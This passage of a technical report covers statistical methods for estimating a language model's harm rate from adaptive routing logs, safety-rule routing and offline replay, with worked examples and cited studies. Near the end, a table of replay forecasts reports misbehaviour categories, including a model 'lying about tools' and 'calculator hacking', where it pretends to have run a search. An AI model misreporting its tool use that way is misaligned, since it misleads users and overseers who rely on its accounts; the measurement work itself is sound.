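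A developer can also choose the model on one set of data and measure its harm rate on another. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) presents a method that searches for the best model on a fixed benchmark, using predicted scores to decide which model to test next. In experiments on six benchmarks, the method needed up to 46% fewer model calls than a standard bandit rule to find the best model 95% of the time. Its intervals describe performance on the benchmark, not on live traffic. But if a developer uses it to pick the candidate before the rollout, the rollout's labels play no part in the choice, so the rollout's interval needs no correction for the rejected versions.

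### Inference for a routing policy learned from the log

A developer may be choosing among thousands of routing policies instead of five versions. For example, they might learn from the log that medical requests should go to the older version and everything else to the candidate, then ask how much harm this policy would prevent. The policy fits chance patterns in the log, so an estimate from the same log will overstate the harm it prevents. Dividing the allowed error among all possible policies can make the intervals very wide.

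Whitehouse and colleagues designed their October 2026 estimate of the best policy's gain for this problem. The baseline here could be to always use the older version. The method works in four steps:

1. Divide the log into blocks of increasing length.
2. At the start of each block, find the policy that did best on all earlier records, giving less weight to records from periods when propensities were low.
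3. Estimate that policy's improvement over the baseline from the new block alone, with inverse-propensity weights.
4. Combine the estimates with weights of 1/σ, as in Kato's standardised interval.

The policies learned early on are worse than the best one, so the estimate tends to be too low. Whitehouse and colleagues prove that this shortfall eventually becomes negligible compared with the standard error, even when several policies are equally good. Simpler methods fail in that case because the policy that looks best is whichever one had the most luck.

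The proof requires known propensities, an unchanging stream of requests, and policies and routing rules of limited complexity. Propensities may shrink, but only at a set rate. Outcomes must also remain uncertain for every kind of request, as in the theorem of Zhan and colleagues. The interval applies only at a sample size fixed in advance, so the team can't read it daily.

In the simulations, learning and evaluating on the same records produced confidence intervals that covered the truth far too rarely. The first design had many equally good policies, and nominal 95% intervals from reused records covered the truth only about 51% to 66% of the time over 250 repetitions. The new method's coverage was close to 95% when propensities were constant or shrank no faster than t^(−1/4), but only about 77% to 82% when they shrank like t^(−1/2). The second design used real ratings of jokes, with the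 most popular joke entered twice. Intervals from reused records covered the truth between 2% and 10% of the time, and coverage did not improve as the number of records grew to 20,000. The estimates from reused records averaged between 2.46 and 3.73, depending on the setting, when the true improvement was about 2.20.

Learning on the first half of the log and evaluating on the second half also gave roughly correct coverage when propensities shrank slowly, but the intervals were wider. The simplicity of this method may be worth the wider intervals for a developer making a single release decision.

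Whitehouse and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment on job-search help for Syrian refugees and Jordanians, in which an adaptive rule gave every option at least a 5% chance. An earlier analysis, which assumed that each group has a single best option, gave an estimate that targeted help raised employment by 4.4 percentage points two months after treatment, with an interval of 2.0 to 6.9. The new method gave an estimate of 2.1 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 5.7.

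For Syrians at two months, the new method gave an estimated gain of 7.1 points, with an interval of 1.3 to 13.0. Whitehouse and colleagues describe this gain as significant, but its interval was the only one of nine, covering three groups at three dates, that excluded zero. Dividing the 5% error rate among all nine would widen it to about −1.2 to 15.4, which includes zero.

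## What if routing was not random, or its probabilities were not logged?

Weighting a log by its propensities works only if the router drew versions at random and the log stores the probability of each draw. Many real logs lack one or both. What a developer can still learn about the candidate's harm rate depends on what is missing:

| What happened | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|
| The router drew at random, but the log holds wrong propensities | Check them against the routing record and correct them |
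| The router drew at random, but the log holds no propensities | Recompute or estimate them |
| The router chose without a random draw | Use the raw rate if the rule is stable, or put bounds on the harm rate |
| Something missing from the log influenced which model answered | Add a randomised sample |

### Wrong propensities on record

Saco tested a large error of this kind in the ten-feature simulation described earlier, where one routing rule gave each unit the treatment that looked better for it about 95% of the time. The table compares, over 1,000 repetitions, inverse-propensity estimates that use the logged propensities with estimates that assume 50% throughout.

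| Units | Coverage, logged propensities | Coverage, assuming 50% | Average error, assuming 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 93.4% | 43.3% | 0.703 |
| 500 | 95.1% | 6.4% | 0.869 |
| 1,000 | 94.7% | 0.5% | 0.943 |
| 2,000 | 95.2% | 0.1% | 0.979 |
| 5,000 | 95.5% | 0.3% | 0.984 |

The true average effect in this design works out to 0.05, so the wrong analysis estimated about 1.03 on average at 5,000 units. The units that gained most from the treatment also tended to have high outcomes without it, so the rule treated mostly high-outcome units, and the equal weights did not correct that imbalance. More data made coverage worse because the interval narrowed around the wrong value. Under the other routing rule, coverage fell from 39.5% at 250 units to 0.1% at 5,000.

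A developer could make the same mistake by reading the candidate's share from a configuration file that the router has since overridden. In the running example, using 10% throughout would give an average estimate of 0.58% when the router raises the share and 0.15% when it cuts the share, against a true rate of 0.2%.

Smaller errors in the propensities reduce coverage most in logs with many harmful outputs. Suppose wrong propensities shift the estimate by 10% of its value. With 15 harmful outputs at a constant share, the standard error is about 26% of the estimate, and a normal interval would still cover the true harm rate about 93% of the time. With 1,000 harmful outputs, the standard error is about 3%, and coverage would drop to 11%.

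### What a calibration check can miss

A simple ratio sharpens Saco's check of logged propensities against the candidate's actual share of each group. If the log is right, the difference between "served" (1 or 0) and π has mean zero given the past, so these differences also form a martingale difference sequence. For a large group, the ratio

Σ(1[candidate served] − π) / √(Σπ(1 − π))

should then usually lie between −2 and 2, provided that the router's reactions don't make the denominator vary too much from run to run.

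Errors in the logged propensities can cancel within a group. Suppose the log shows a propensity of 10% for 50,000 requests, but a bug sends the candidate only 2% of the riskiest tenth and 10.9% of the rest. The candidate still answers about 5,000 requests, so the check passes. If all the harm comes from the riskiest tenth, the inverse-propensity estimate averages 0.04% instead of the true 0.2%. Repeating the check by request type would expose the bug, because the candidate would have answered about 100 of the riskiest requests instead of the expected 500.

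The check is also weakest where the weights are largest. Among 10,000 requests logged with a propensity of 0.5%, the candidate should answer 50, give or take 7. If the true propensity were 0.6%, it would answer about 60. That difference could easily be chance, but every harmful output in that group would be weighted 20% too heavily.

Grouping requests by logged variables cannot reveal that routing depended on something the log omits. For example, suppose the router sent the candidate 20% of requests from one kind of account and none from another. If the log recorded neither the account type nor anything related to it, a logged propensity of 10% could pass every check.

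### Recovering propensities that nobody logged

A developer who saved the router's state can often recover the missing probabilities. Thompson sampling, for example, draws a plausible value for each version and picks the version with the best one, so it can run without calculating the probability of picking each version. Repeating that draw 10,000 times from the saved state would estimate a 2% probability with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, or 7% of its value. More draws would reduce the error.

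If the state is gone, the developer can still estimate the candidate's harm rate from the log alone, provided that routing did not depend on the request and the rule changed only at known times. The developer divides the log into periods between updates, calculates the candidate's raw harm rate in each, and averages these rates, weighting each by the total number of requests in its period. Labels can't influence routing within a period, so each raw rate is unbiased as long as the candidate answered at least one request. In the earlier run with 12 harmful outputs before a cut and 2 after it, the rates are 12/5,000 and 2/1,000, and their average is 0.22%, the same as the estimate from logged propensities.

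This amounts to estimating each propensity by the candidate's share in the same period. Kato, McAlinn and Yasui estimate propensities only from earlier records, so their estimates lag when a router changes suddenly, as described above.

When routing depends on the request, the developer has to model that dependence. Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, did this for a health coach built on a language model. Seven students rated 280 of its answers. The researchers wanted to know how the ratings and other outcomes would change if the coach used tools, such as web search or code, more or less often. They proceeded in four steps:

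1. They trained one classifier to predict which tool the coach would use, if any, and another to predict whether it would write a concise or a detailed answer.
2. They multiplied the two predicted probabilities to get a propensity for each combination.
3. They divided the probability under the policy being evaluated by this propensity, and capped the ratio at 50.
4. They resampled the 23 sessions to get confidence intervals.

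The policy of always using a tool had the highest estimated total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524). The policy of never using a tool scored 0.044 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198). The intervals overlap, and Ozolcer and Bae describe their findings as early.

Their propensity models were a weak basis for intervals. The average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.157 for tools and 0.050 for style. For example, if a classifier predicts 10% when the true frequency is 25.7%, an answer gets a weight of 10 instead of 3.9. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that tool use and style are independent given the logged features, which fails if the coach tends to write longer answers whenever it runs code. At most 0.29% of the ratios exceeded the cap, but that doesn't show that the propensities are right.

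A correct harm predictor can make up for wrong propensities, and *Doubly-Robust Off-Policy Evaluation with Estimated Logging Policy* (2024) builds its estimator on this property. But when the harm is rare, the estimate has to rely mainly on the propensity model. The earlier run has 100,000 routing decisions for learning propensities, but only 14 harmful outputs for learning risk.

### When does a deterministic router allow ordinary error bars?

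Some routers, such as those that use upper-confidence-bound rules, don't choose at random, so each request's propensity is 0 or 1 given the past. Inverse-propensity weights can't represent the requests with a propensity of 0, so the developer has to fall back on the raw rate.

The raw rate has a normal limit if the routing rule is *stable*, a condition Lai and Wei introduced in 1982. A rule is stable if N/n\* approaches 1 as the number of requests T grows, where N is the candidate's number of answers and n\* is a number that is fixed in advance for each T and grows without limit.

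Praharaj and Khamaru show why this is enough by splitting the standardised error of the raw rate into two factors:

√N · (raw rate − θ) = √(n\*/N) · (1/√n\*) · Σ 1[candidate served] · (Y − θ)

Under stability, √(n\*/N) approaches 1. If the router's choice does not depend on the request, each term in the sum has mean zero given the past, because the router chooses a version before the label exists. Each answered request adds θ(1 − θ) to the summed conditional variance, so dividing the sum by n\* gives θ(1 − θ) · N/n\*. Under stability, this ratio approaches θ(1 − θ) in every run, which is the first condition of the martingale central limit theorem. The ordinary standard error, √(θ(1 − θ)/N), then gives an interval of the right width in a long log.

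The raw rate can still be biased in a shorter log. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) works out the main part of this bias for several stable rules.

One stable rule is UCB-1, which picks the version with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 log T / n)

where n is the number of times the rule has picked that version so far. Suppose it routes 100,000 requests between a candidate with a harm rate of 0.2% and an older version with a rate of 0.1%, counting each safe output as a reward of 1. At 50,000 answers each, the added bonus is 2.1 percentage points, about 20 times the difference between the versions. The candidate would therefore end up with about 47,700 requests, typically give or take 600. That is good for the error bars, but the router would barely protect users from a candidate that is twice as harmful.

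### Stability costs performance

Bandit researchers measure performance by *regret*, the total expected reward lost by not always choosing the best option. With K options and T rounds, UCB-1's worst-case regret grows like √(KT log T), while the best possible rate is √(KT). The nine rules that Praharaj and Khamaru proved unstable all reach the √(KT) rate.

In MOSS, the oldest of these rules, the bonus is √(max{0, log(T/(Kn))}/n), which falls to zero once an option has had its equal share, T/K, of the picks. Near that point, small chance differences between the averages decide which option gets the remaining traffic. The proof of instability is by contradiction. If the rule were stable, two identical options would have had nearly equal traffic after the first quarter of the log. But one option would still have a chance of finishing with at least three quarters of all picks, and that chance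 would not shrink to zero as the log grows, which contradicts stability. A bonus of q/√n gives a stable rule if q grows faster than √(2 log log T), as UCB-1's does.

Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, extended the conflict beyond these particular rules. They state that no rule whose regret stays below a constant times √T can be stable, even if it chooses at random. A short argument for two options with normally distributed rewards shows why:

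1. Suppose the rule is stable and splits traffic evenly when the options are equally good.
2. Make one option worse by c/√T. With T observations, no test can reliably distinguish this gap from zero, so an event whose probability vanishes in the equal case also vanishes here. The rule must still split traffic almost evenly.
3. About T/2 picks then lose c/√T each, for a total regret of about c√T/2.
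4. This holds however large c is, so no constant times √T can limit the regret.

Halder and colleagues restore stability by adding a penalty to EXP3, a rule that chooses options at random. When options tie, many ways of splitting traffic are equally good, so the rule need not settle on one. The penalty makes a single split the best, but it also multiplies regret by a power of log T.

*Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (Yan and Zhong, 2026) offers a repair for Thompson sampling that needs less extra exploration. It either increases the variance of the algorithm's random draws or adds a bonus to their centre. Both versions divide traffic evenly among options tied for best and make ordinary intervals around the raw average valid in the limit. The extra exploration can grow as slowly as log log log T. This helps a developer who expects to lose the propensities, but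 it has to be in place before the rollout.

Ordinary Thompson sampling is stable when one option is clearly best. *Efficient Inference after Directionally Stable Adaptive Experiments* (Shen, Zenati and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 result by Han showing that the number of picks then settles for every option. But one version is seldom clearly best when harm is rare and the versions have similar harm rates.

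Regret alone doesn't show whether a router is stable. *Toward the Optimal Regret-Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that two algorithms with similar regret can divide traffic very differently from run to run. A developer could simulate the router many times with plausible harm rates and check how much the candidate's final count varies. Wide variation would suggest that the interval may fail but wouldn't prove it, because *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026) describes stability as a sufficient condition and says only that normality "likely fails" for the regret-optimal rules.

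### A router with the wrong model can settle in two ways

Stability is harder to achieve when a router predicts rewards from the request. LinUCB, a common rule of this kind, assumes each option's reward is a linear function of the request's features. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits*, ran LinUCB in a setting where that assumption was false.

Each request had a single feature, x, equal to −4 or 1 with equal probability. The average reward was 1/2 for option A and 1/12 for option B, whatever the value of x. LinUCB's model was reward = slope × x, with no constant term, so it couldn't represent a reward that was the same for both values of x. The fitted slope for each option therefore depended on which requests that option had received.

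Suppose A has mostly received requests with x = −4. Its slope is then about −1/8, which correctly predicts 1/2 at x = −4 but predicts −1/8 at x = 1. If B has mostly received requests with x = 1, its slope is about 1/12, which predicts 1/12 at x = 1 and −1/3 at x = −4. LinUCB therefore keeps sending requests with x = −4 to A and requests with x = 1 to B. If A starts with mostly x = 1 and B with mostly x = −4, the same calculation preserves that split. In both cases, each option ends up with about half the traffic, even though A is better for every request.

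Guo and Xu repeated this 2,500 times with 10,000 requests per run, keeping every propensity at or above 1%. Early chance events determined which pattern a run settled into. The unweighted estimate of the slope clustered around two different values, so it didn't approach the target. The inverse-propensity-weighted estimate did approach it, but its distribution was far from a bell curve because its variance depended on the pattern. Standardising each term addresses this, but it needs the 1% floor and the logged propensities, neither of which LinUCB would provide without random choices.

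Guo and Xu found that routers are more likely to be stable if they ignore the request or if their probabilities change smoothly with predicted reward. Shen and colleagues prove a more favourable result for LinUCB, whose traffic needs to settle only in the respects that matter for the quantity being estimated, and does so when the linear model is right. However, their theory assumes equally noisy outcomes, and the variance of a harm label, p(1 − p), differs between risky and harmless requests.

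Even a stable router gives a misleading raw harm rate if it routes requests by risk. In the earlier case, one request in ten has a 2% chance of an unsafe answer and the rest have none. If a deterministic router sends all the risky requests to the older version, the candidate's raw harm rate is zero in every run, although its true rate is 0.2%.

### Requests that could never reach the candidate

Developers often create this gap on purpose with safety rules. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic announced that the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer queries on some topics, such as certain cybersecurity requests, in place of its new model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic said these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests.

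Let q be the share of requests that such a rule always sends elsewhere. The candidate's harm rate on all traffic is

θ = (1 − q) · θ(unflagged) + q · θ(flagged)

The log can reveal q and the candidate's rate on unflagged requests, but it contains no candidate answers to flagged ones. The rate on those could be anything from 0 to 1, so

(1 − q) · θ(unflagged) ≤ θ ≤ (1 − q) · θ(unflagged) + q

If q is 2% and the unflagged rate is 0.2%, the harm rate lies between 0.196% and 2.196%. The gap of 2 percentage points is ten times the harm rate in the running example, and no amount of further logging under the same rule would narrow it. At q = 5% the gap would be 5 points. (Anthropic's figure counts sessions, so the share of individual requests could be different.)

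Sampling error adds to this uncertainty. A developer can score every flagged request 0 to estimate the lower bound and 1 to estimate the upper bound, keeping the ordinary scores for unflagged requests. Neither constant depends on a later label, so the errors around each bound still have mean zero given the past. The lower limit of the confidence interval for the lower bound and the upper limit of the interval for the upper bound then give a range for the harm rate.

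*DOLCE* (2025) describes such bounds, which go back to Charles Manski's work in 1990. It also describes the alternative of changing the quantity to be estimated, which is often better for a release decision. If the safety rule will stay in force, the older version will keep answering flagged requests, and the harm rate of those answers can be measured from the log. If 1% of them are unsafe, the whole system's harm rate is 0.196% + 2% × 1%, or 0.216%.

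That figure no longer applies once the developer relaxes the rule. Anthropic was already working to reduce false positives, and it gave selected organisations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Such decisions depend on how the candidate behaves on flagged requests. To show that the overall harm rate would be below 0.3% without the rule, the developer in the example would need evidence, which offline tests could supply, that the candidate fails on fewer than 5.2% of flagged requests.

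Without such tests, an analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming that similar requests carry similar risks. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) limits how quickly the expected outcome can change with the request's features and calculates the highest and lowest values consistent with that limit and the observed data. In two partly simulated examples, these bounds contained the true value and were narrower than bounds calculated without the assumption.

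Suppose a safety rule flags every request that a classifier scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The candidate fails on 1% of requests just below the threshold, and the analyst assumes that this risk rises by at most 10 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in score. If flagged requests are spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, their average risk is at most 11%, which lowers the upper bound on the harm rate from 2.196% to 0.416%.

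That improvement comes entirely from the assumed limit, which developers can't test above the threshold using the log. Designers add a safety rule because they expect risk to rise there, possibly very steeply. A developer using these bounds should therefore report how they change under several assumed limits.

### When users choose the model

In many products the user picks the model, so the cause of the choice may be missing from the log. Suppose 1% of requests come from people trying to provoke unsafe answers. The candidate gives an unsafe answer to 20% of these requests and to no others, so its harm rate across all requests would be 0.2%. If these people choose the candidate for half of their requests and everyone else chooses it for 10%, the candidate answers 10.4% of all requests and its raw harm rate is 0.96%. If they choose it for only 2% of their requests, its raw harm rate is 0.04%.

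Using the candidate's overall share of traffic as the propensity would give the same wrong rates, and the calibration check would still pass. The estimate can be nearly five times too high or five times too low, and a larger log would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

Part of the problem may disappear if the log stores the full text of each request and reviewers judge answers without knowing who asked. A user's intentions can then affect the label only through what the user wrote, which the analyst can include in the propensity model. User complaints are harder to use as labels because two people can react differently to the same answer.

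Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, study this harder case, in which a hidden trait of the user affects both the choice of model and the judgement of its answer. They combine the large log with new outputs generated offline and a small experiment that assigns models at random. The experiment shows how people judge a given output when their traits don't influence which model they get. The offline outputs show what each model would have written, and averaging the expected judgements over them gives each model's value.

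Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the offline outputs are sufficient, and that the log only helps reduce error. Their proof assumes that the experiment draws on the same population of requests as the deployment, that people judge outputs the same way in both, and that the offline outputs match those of the live system. It also covers only single exchanges. In a longer conversation, the user's hidden traits affect later messages and therefore later outputs.

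They tested several ways of using the log on summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. A language model had scored the summaries, and they simulated both the users' choices and the experiment. The table shows the average quality lost over 30 repetitions, on a scale from 0 to 1, by recommending a model other than the best one for each article.

| Records in the log | Randomised labels | Experiment only | Best method using the log |
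|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log helped when there were only 20 randomised labels, but with 200 the experiment alone did about as well. These sample sizes don't apply to rare harms. At a harm rate of 0.2%, 200 answers from the candidate would contain 0.4 harmful outputs on average. Typical errors in the estimated value of a model were also between 0.02 and 0.16, at least ten times that harm rate.

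A randomised sample still solves the problem if it is large enough. The marked 1% draw described earlier works here too if it overrides the user's choice, because no hidden trait can then affect which of these requests reach the candidate. Collecting the 7,700 answers calculated earlier for a harm rate of 0.2% would take 770,000 requests. In the 100,000-request rollout, the sample would contain only about two harmful outputs, which is enough for a rough upper bound but not for a precise estimate.

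## What if the candidate served none of the logged traffic?

A developer often wants to know the candidate's harm rate before anyone uses it. Every propensity in the log is then zero, so the weight 1/π is undefined, however carefully the router's choices were logged. The developer can instead reweight the older versions' outputs by how likely the candidate was to write them, or use *replay*, which means running the candidate offline on logged requests and labelling its outputs. Reweighting needs no new outputs, but it fails for answers of ordinary length.

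### Reweighting old outputs

A harm label describes a text, whichever model wrote it. If an older version gave an unsafe answer, the same answer to the same request would have been unsafe from the candidate. Write q₀(a | X) for the older version's probability of writing answer a to request X, and q₁(a | X) for the candidate's. The weight on a logged answer is

W = q₁(a | X) / q₀(a | X)

and the estimated harm rate is the average of W · Y. An unsafe answer that the older version writes once in 1,000 attempts and the candidate twice gets a weight of 2.

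Given the request, the mean of W · Y is Σₐ q₀ · (q₁/q₀) · Y(a) = Σₐ q₁ · Y(a), which is the candidate's true harm probability p(X). This holds whichever older version answered, as long as q₀ is that version's probability of giving the response. The errors therefore still form a martingale difference sequence, and the router's propensities are not needed. The difficulty is that the weights can vary widely.

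A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the token probabilities. The logarithm of W is therefore a sum with one term per token. Suppose that there are T tokens and that the terms are independent with standard deviation s. For a long answer, log W is then roughly normal with variance v = T · s². The average weight has to be 1, because the candidate's probabilities add up to 1, and this fixes the mean of log W at −v/2. The mean squared weight is then

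E[W²] = e^v

The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted outputs that would give the same precision. For a log of n outputs, it is n/E[W²] = n · e^(−v).

| Tokens | Deviation per token | v | Loss of sample | Effective sample from 100,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 2-fold | 47,000 |
| 300 | 0.1 | 3 | 20-fold | 5,000 |
| 300 | 0.2 | 12 | 160,000-fold | less than 1 |
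| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 22,000-fold | 5 |

A deviation of 0.1 means that the two models' probabilities for a typical token differ by about 10%, which is a small change between model versions. Real token terms are not independent, and the loss is worse if they are positively correlated.

If the harm rate is 0.2% and the weights are unrelated to harm, the fifteen-output rule requires about 154,000 labelled old outputs at a deviation of 0.1, and about 1.25 billion at a deviation of 0.2.

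The failure is also hard to notice. At a deviation of 0.2, about one output in 3,800 has a weight above 400, and these outputs carry half of the total weight. The median weight is 0.0025. If 200 of the 100,000 old outputs were harmful, about 95% of such logs would contain no harmful output with a weight above 400. In those logs, the estimate is on average half of the true harm rate, and the observed spread does not indicate that it is too low.

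Harms that only the candidate produces are even harder to estimate, because the log contains no examples to reweight. Suppose the candidate gives a new kind of unsafe answer once in 1,000 requests, and the older version would give it once in 10 million. The correct weight for such an answer is 10,000, but a log of 100,000 outputs has only about a 1% chance of containing one. If it contains none, the estimated rate of this harm is zero.

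### A test of these weights on real models

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tried output-level weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The logged answers came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They evaluated four configurations: an identical clone with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a version made deliberately unhelpful. GPT-5 scored the quality of every answer, and they treated its scores as the truth. To get the weights, they fed each logged answer back through the logging model and the configuration being evaluated, and read off the token probabilities.

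| Configuration | Effective sample, raw weights | Effective sample, stabilised weights | Inflation of the standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 1.9-fold |
| New system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 60.5-fold |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 23.8-fold |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 37.6-fold |

For the clone, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample 100%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the loss to inconsistent token probabilities from the service that hosted the model. In the lognormal approximation, a deviation of only 0.07 per token over 300 tokens would produce the same loss. A developer can avoid part of this problem by storing token probabilities when its own models generate their answers.

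Landesberg and Narayan expected to fix the method by smoothing the weights so that each depended only on the score from a cheap automatic judge. The effective sample rose above 80%, but the estimates put two configurations in the right order only 47% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They call this their main surprise. An effective sample of 95% means that the weights vary by only about 22% around 1, so the estimate must stay close to the old model's average. Using it for a safety decision amounts to reporting the old model's harm rate as the candidate's.

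They attribute this to poor coverage. For each configuration, they defined a set of typical answers that contained 90% of its own answers. Excluding the clone, only 19% to 49% of the logged answers fell within these sets. In their formula for the smallest possible standard error, however, these shares account for a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the 24-fold to 61-fold inflation must therefore come from uneven weights within the typical set, as the lognormal calculation suggests.

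When each configuration generated new answers and the same cheap judge scored them, after calibration against some of the GPT-5 scores, the order was right 94% of the time. Intervals that allowed for the calibration contained the true value about 95% of the time. Adding the weighted log to the new answers didn't improve the ranking. Landesberg and Narayan recommend generating new answers whenever possible, and using logged ones only if the two models are nearly identical or the outputs are short.

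### Matching outputs by meaning

Two models seldom write the same 300 tokens, but they often write answers that mean much the same. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, use this to avoid probability ratios altogether. Their method needs a labelled set of n old outputs and an unlabelled set of N new outputs from the candidate:

1. An embedding model turns each request and its answer into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together.
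2. An optimal-transport calculation chooses non-negative weights wᵢ on the old outputs, adding up to 1, so that the weighted old outputs lie as close as possible to the new ones.
3. An automatic evaluator ĝ predicts the label of every output, old and new.
4. The estimate is the evaluator's average on the new outputs plus a weighted average of its errors on the old ones:

(1/N) Σ ĝ(new output j) + Σ wᵢ · (Yᵢ − ĝ(old output i))

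This has the same structure as the doubly robust score, with wᵢ in place of the inverse propensity. Because the weights can be chosen freely, the exact solution to step 2 matches each new output with its nearest labelled old output, and wᵢ is the share of new outputs matched with output i. Xiang and colleagues compute a smoothed version of this solution.

They tested the method on win rates, the share of comparisons in which people preferred a model's answer to an opponent's. In the Chatbot Arena tests, they used 1,600 labelled answers from Koala-13B, a much weaker model, to predict the win rates of GPT-4 (75.5%) and GPT-3.5 Turbo (60.7%). In the other tests, they used 1,400 or 1,600 answers from a pool of Llama and Qwen models to predict the win rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or of a mixture of Claude and human answers. Five small models together served as the evaluator. The table gives average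 absolute errors over ten repetitions.

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability ratios | 0.414 | 0.272 | 0.273 | 0.263 |
| Estimated ratios plus evaluator | 0.088 | 0.065 | 0.125 | 0.129 |
| Equal weights plus evaluator | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.139 | 0.105 |
| Optimal transport plus evaluator | 0.049 | 0.010 | 0.103 | 0.071 |

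Optimal transport had the lowest error in every column, but the evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The token probabilities were unavailable, so the competing methods used ratios estimated by a classifier. The ten runs of the GPT-4 test each drew 1,600 of the same 1,615 labelled answers, so they used almost the same data. With a simpler embedding based on word counts, optimal transport lost its lead over the method that combines estimated ratios with an evaluator in two of four Chatbot Arena comparisons.

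For a rare harm, the method has more basic problems. Its smallest error, one percentage point, is five times the harm rate in the running example. Xiang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges, but they give no confidence interval, and the convergence rate they prove is slow. Part of the error shrinks like n^(−1/d), where d is roughly the number of independent directions in which the embedded texts vary. If d is 10, halving that part takes about 1,000 times as many labelled outputs, whereas halving the error of an ordinary average takes four times as many.

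The proof also assumes that the evaluator's errors change smoothly with meaning. This assumption can fail for harm, because two sets of medical instructions that differ only in the dose would be represented as almost identical even if only one is harmful.

The method already requires new outputs from the candidate, so it saves labeling but not model runs. That makes sense when a human must produce every label. If an automatic classifier can supply the harm labels, the developer can use it to label the new outputs instead.

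### Why the router stops mattering in replay

In replay, the developer draws m requests at random from the whole log, regardless of which version answered them. The candidate answers each request once, offline, and a classifier or reviewer labels the answer. The router had no effect on which requests arrived. If the requests are independent draws from one stream, so are the sampled ones, and each new label is 1 with probability θ. The number of harmful outputs is then binomial, so the exact binomial bound described earlier applies.

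The earlier test for a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 needed 19 million requests with a live 1% sample. Replay needs only 194,000 logged requests, and no user sees the candidate's harmful answers.

The sample has to come from all requests. If a developer replayed only the requests that one older version answered, and the router had steered risky requests away from that version, the estimate would be too low.

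Answering the same request many times is no substitute for more requests. With k answers to each of n requests, the variance of the estimate is

( E[p(X)(1 − p(X))]/k + Var(p(X)) ) / n

Increasing k, the number of answers per request, shrinks only the first term, the variance within requests. If one request in a hundred carries a 20% risk and the rest carry none, ten answers per request reduce the total variance by a factor of 3.6 rather than 10. The labels from one request also depend on one another, so the binomial bound no longer applies to the total count. The developer should average the labels within each request and compute the interval from the spread of those averages across requests.

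### How well has replay predicted live harm?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's test of replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The researchers sampled user messages at random, kept the conversation up to that point, and had the next model write the reply. GPT-5 graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and later graded live traffic the same way to measure the rates there. The researchers froze their GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release but before looking at the live results. They made the forecasts for earlier releases retrospectively.

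Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the live rate of disallowed content changed by at least half, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold for the predicted rates, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically produce a forecast of about 7 or 15.

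A selection of the GPT-5.4 results shows how uneven the errors were. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Live rate, previous model | Replay forecast | Live rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
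| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, was 21 times too low. Replay scored better than a forecast of no change in 11 of 20 categories, but slightly worse on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least half, replay did better in 8, though a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

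The forecasts used conversations from GPT-5.2, of which the study had about 200,000. If each forecast used that many replays, a 95% binomial interval around it would have contained the later live rate in only about 11 of the 20 categories. In eight of the nine misses, the interval was too low, so it understated the harm. For harassment, a typical miss, the interval would have run from about 29 to 46 per 100,000, and the live rate was 63.

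More replays would not have helped, because the errors came from differences between replay and live use. Williams and colleagues measured the effect of the test environment by replaying GPT-5.4 on its own live conversations and comparing the result with the live rate. They measured the effect of using old conversations by comparing replays on GPT-5.2's conversations with replays on GPT-5.4's. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. They suspect the main cause was that replay used a different sampling pipeline from live use, a problem they have since fixed.

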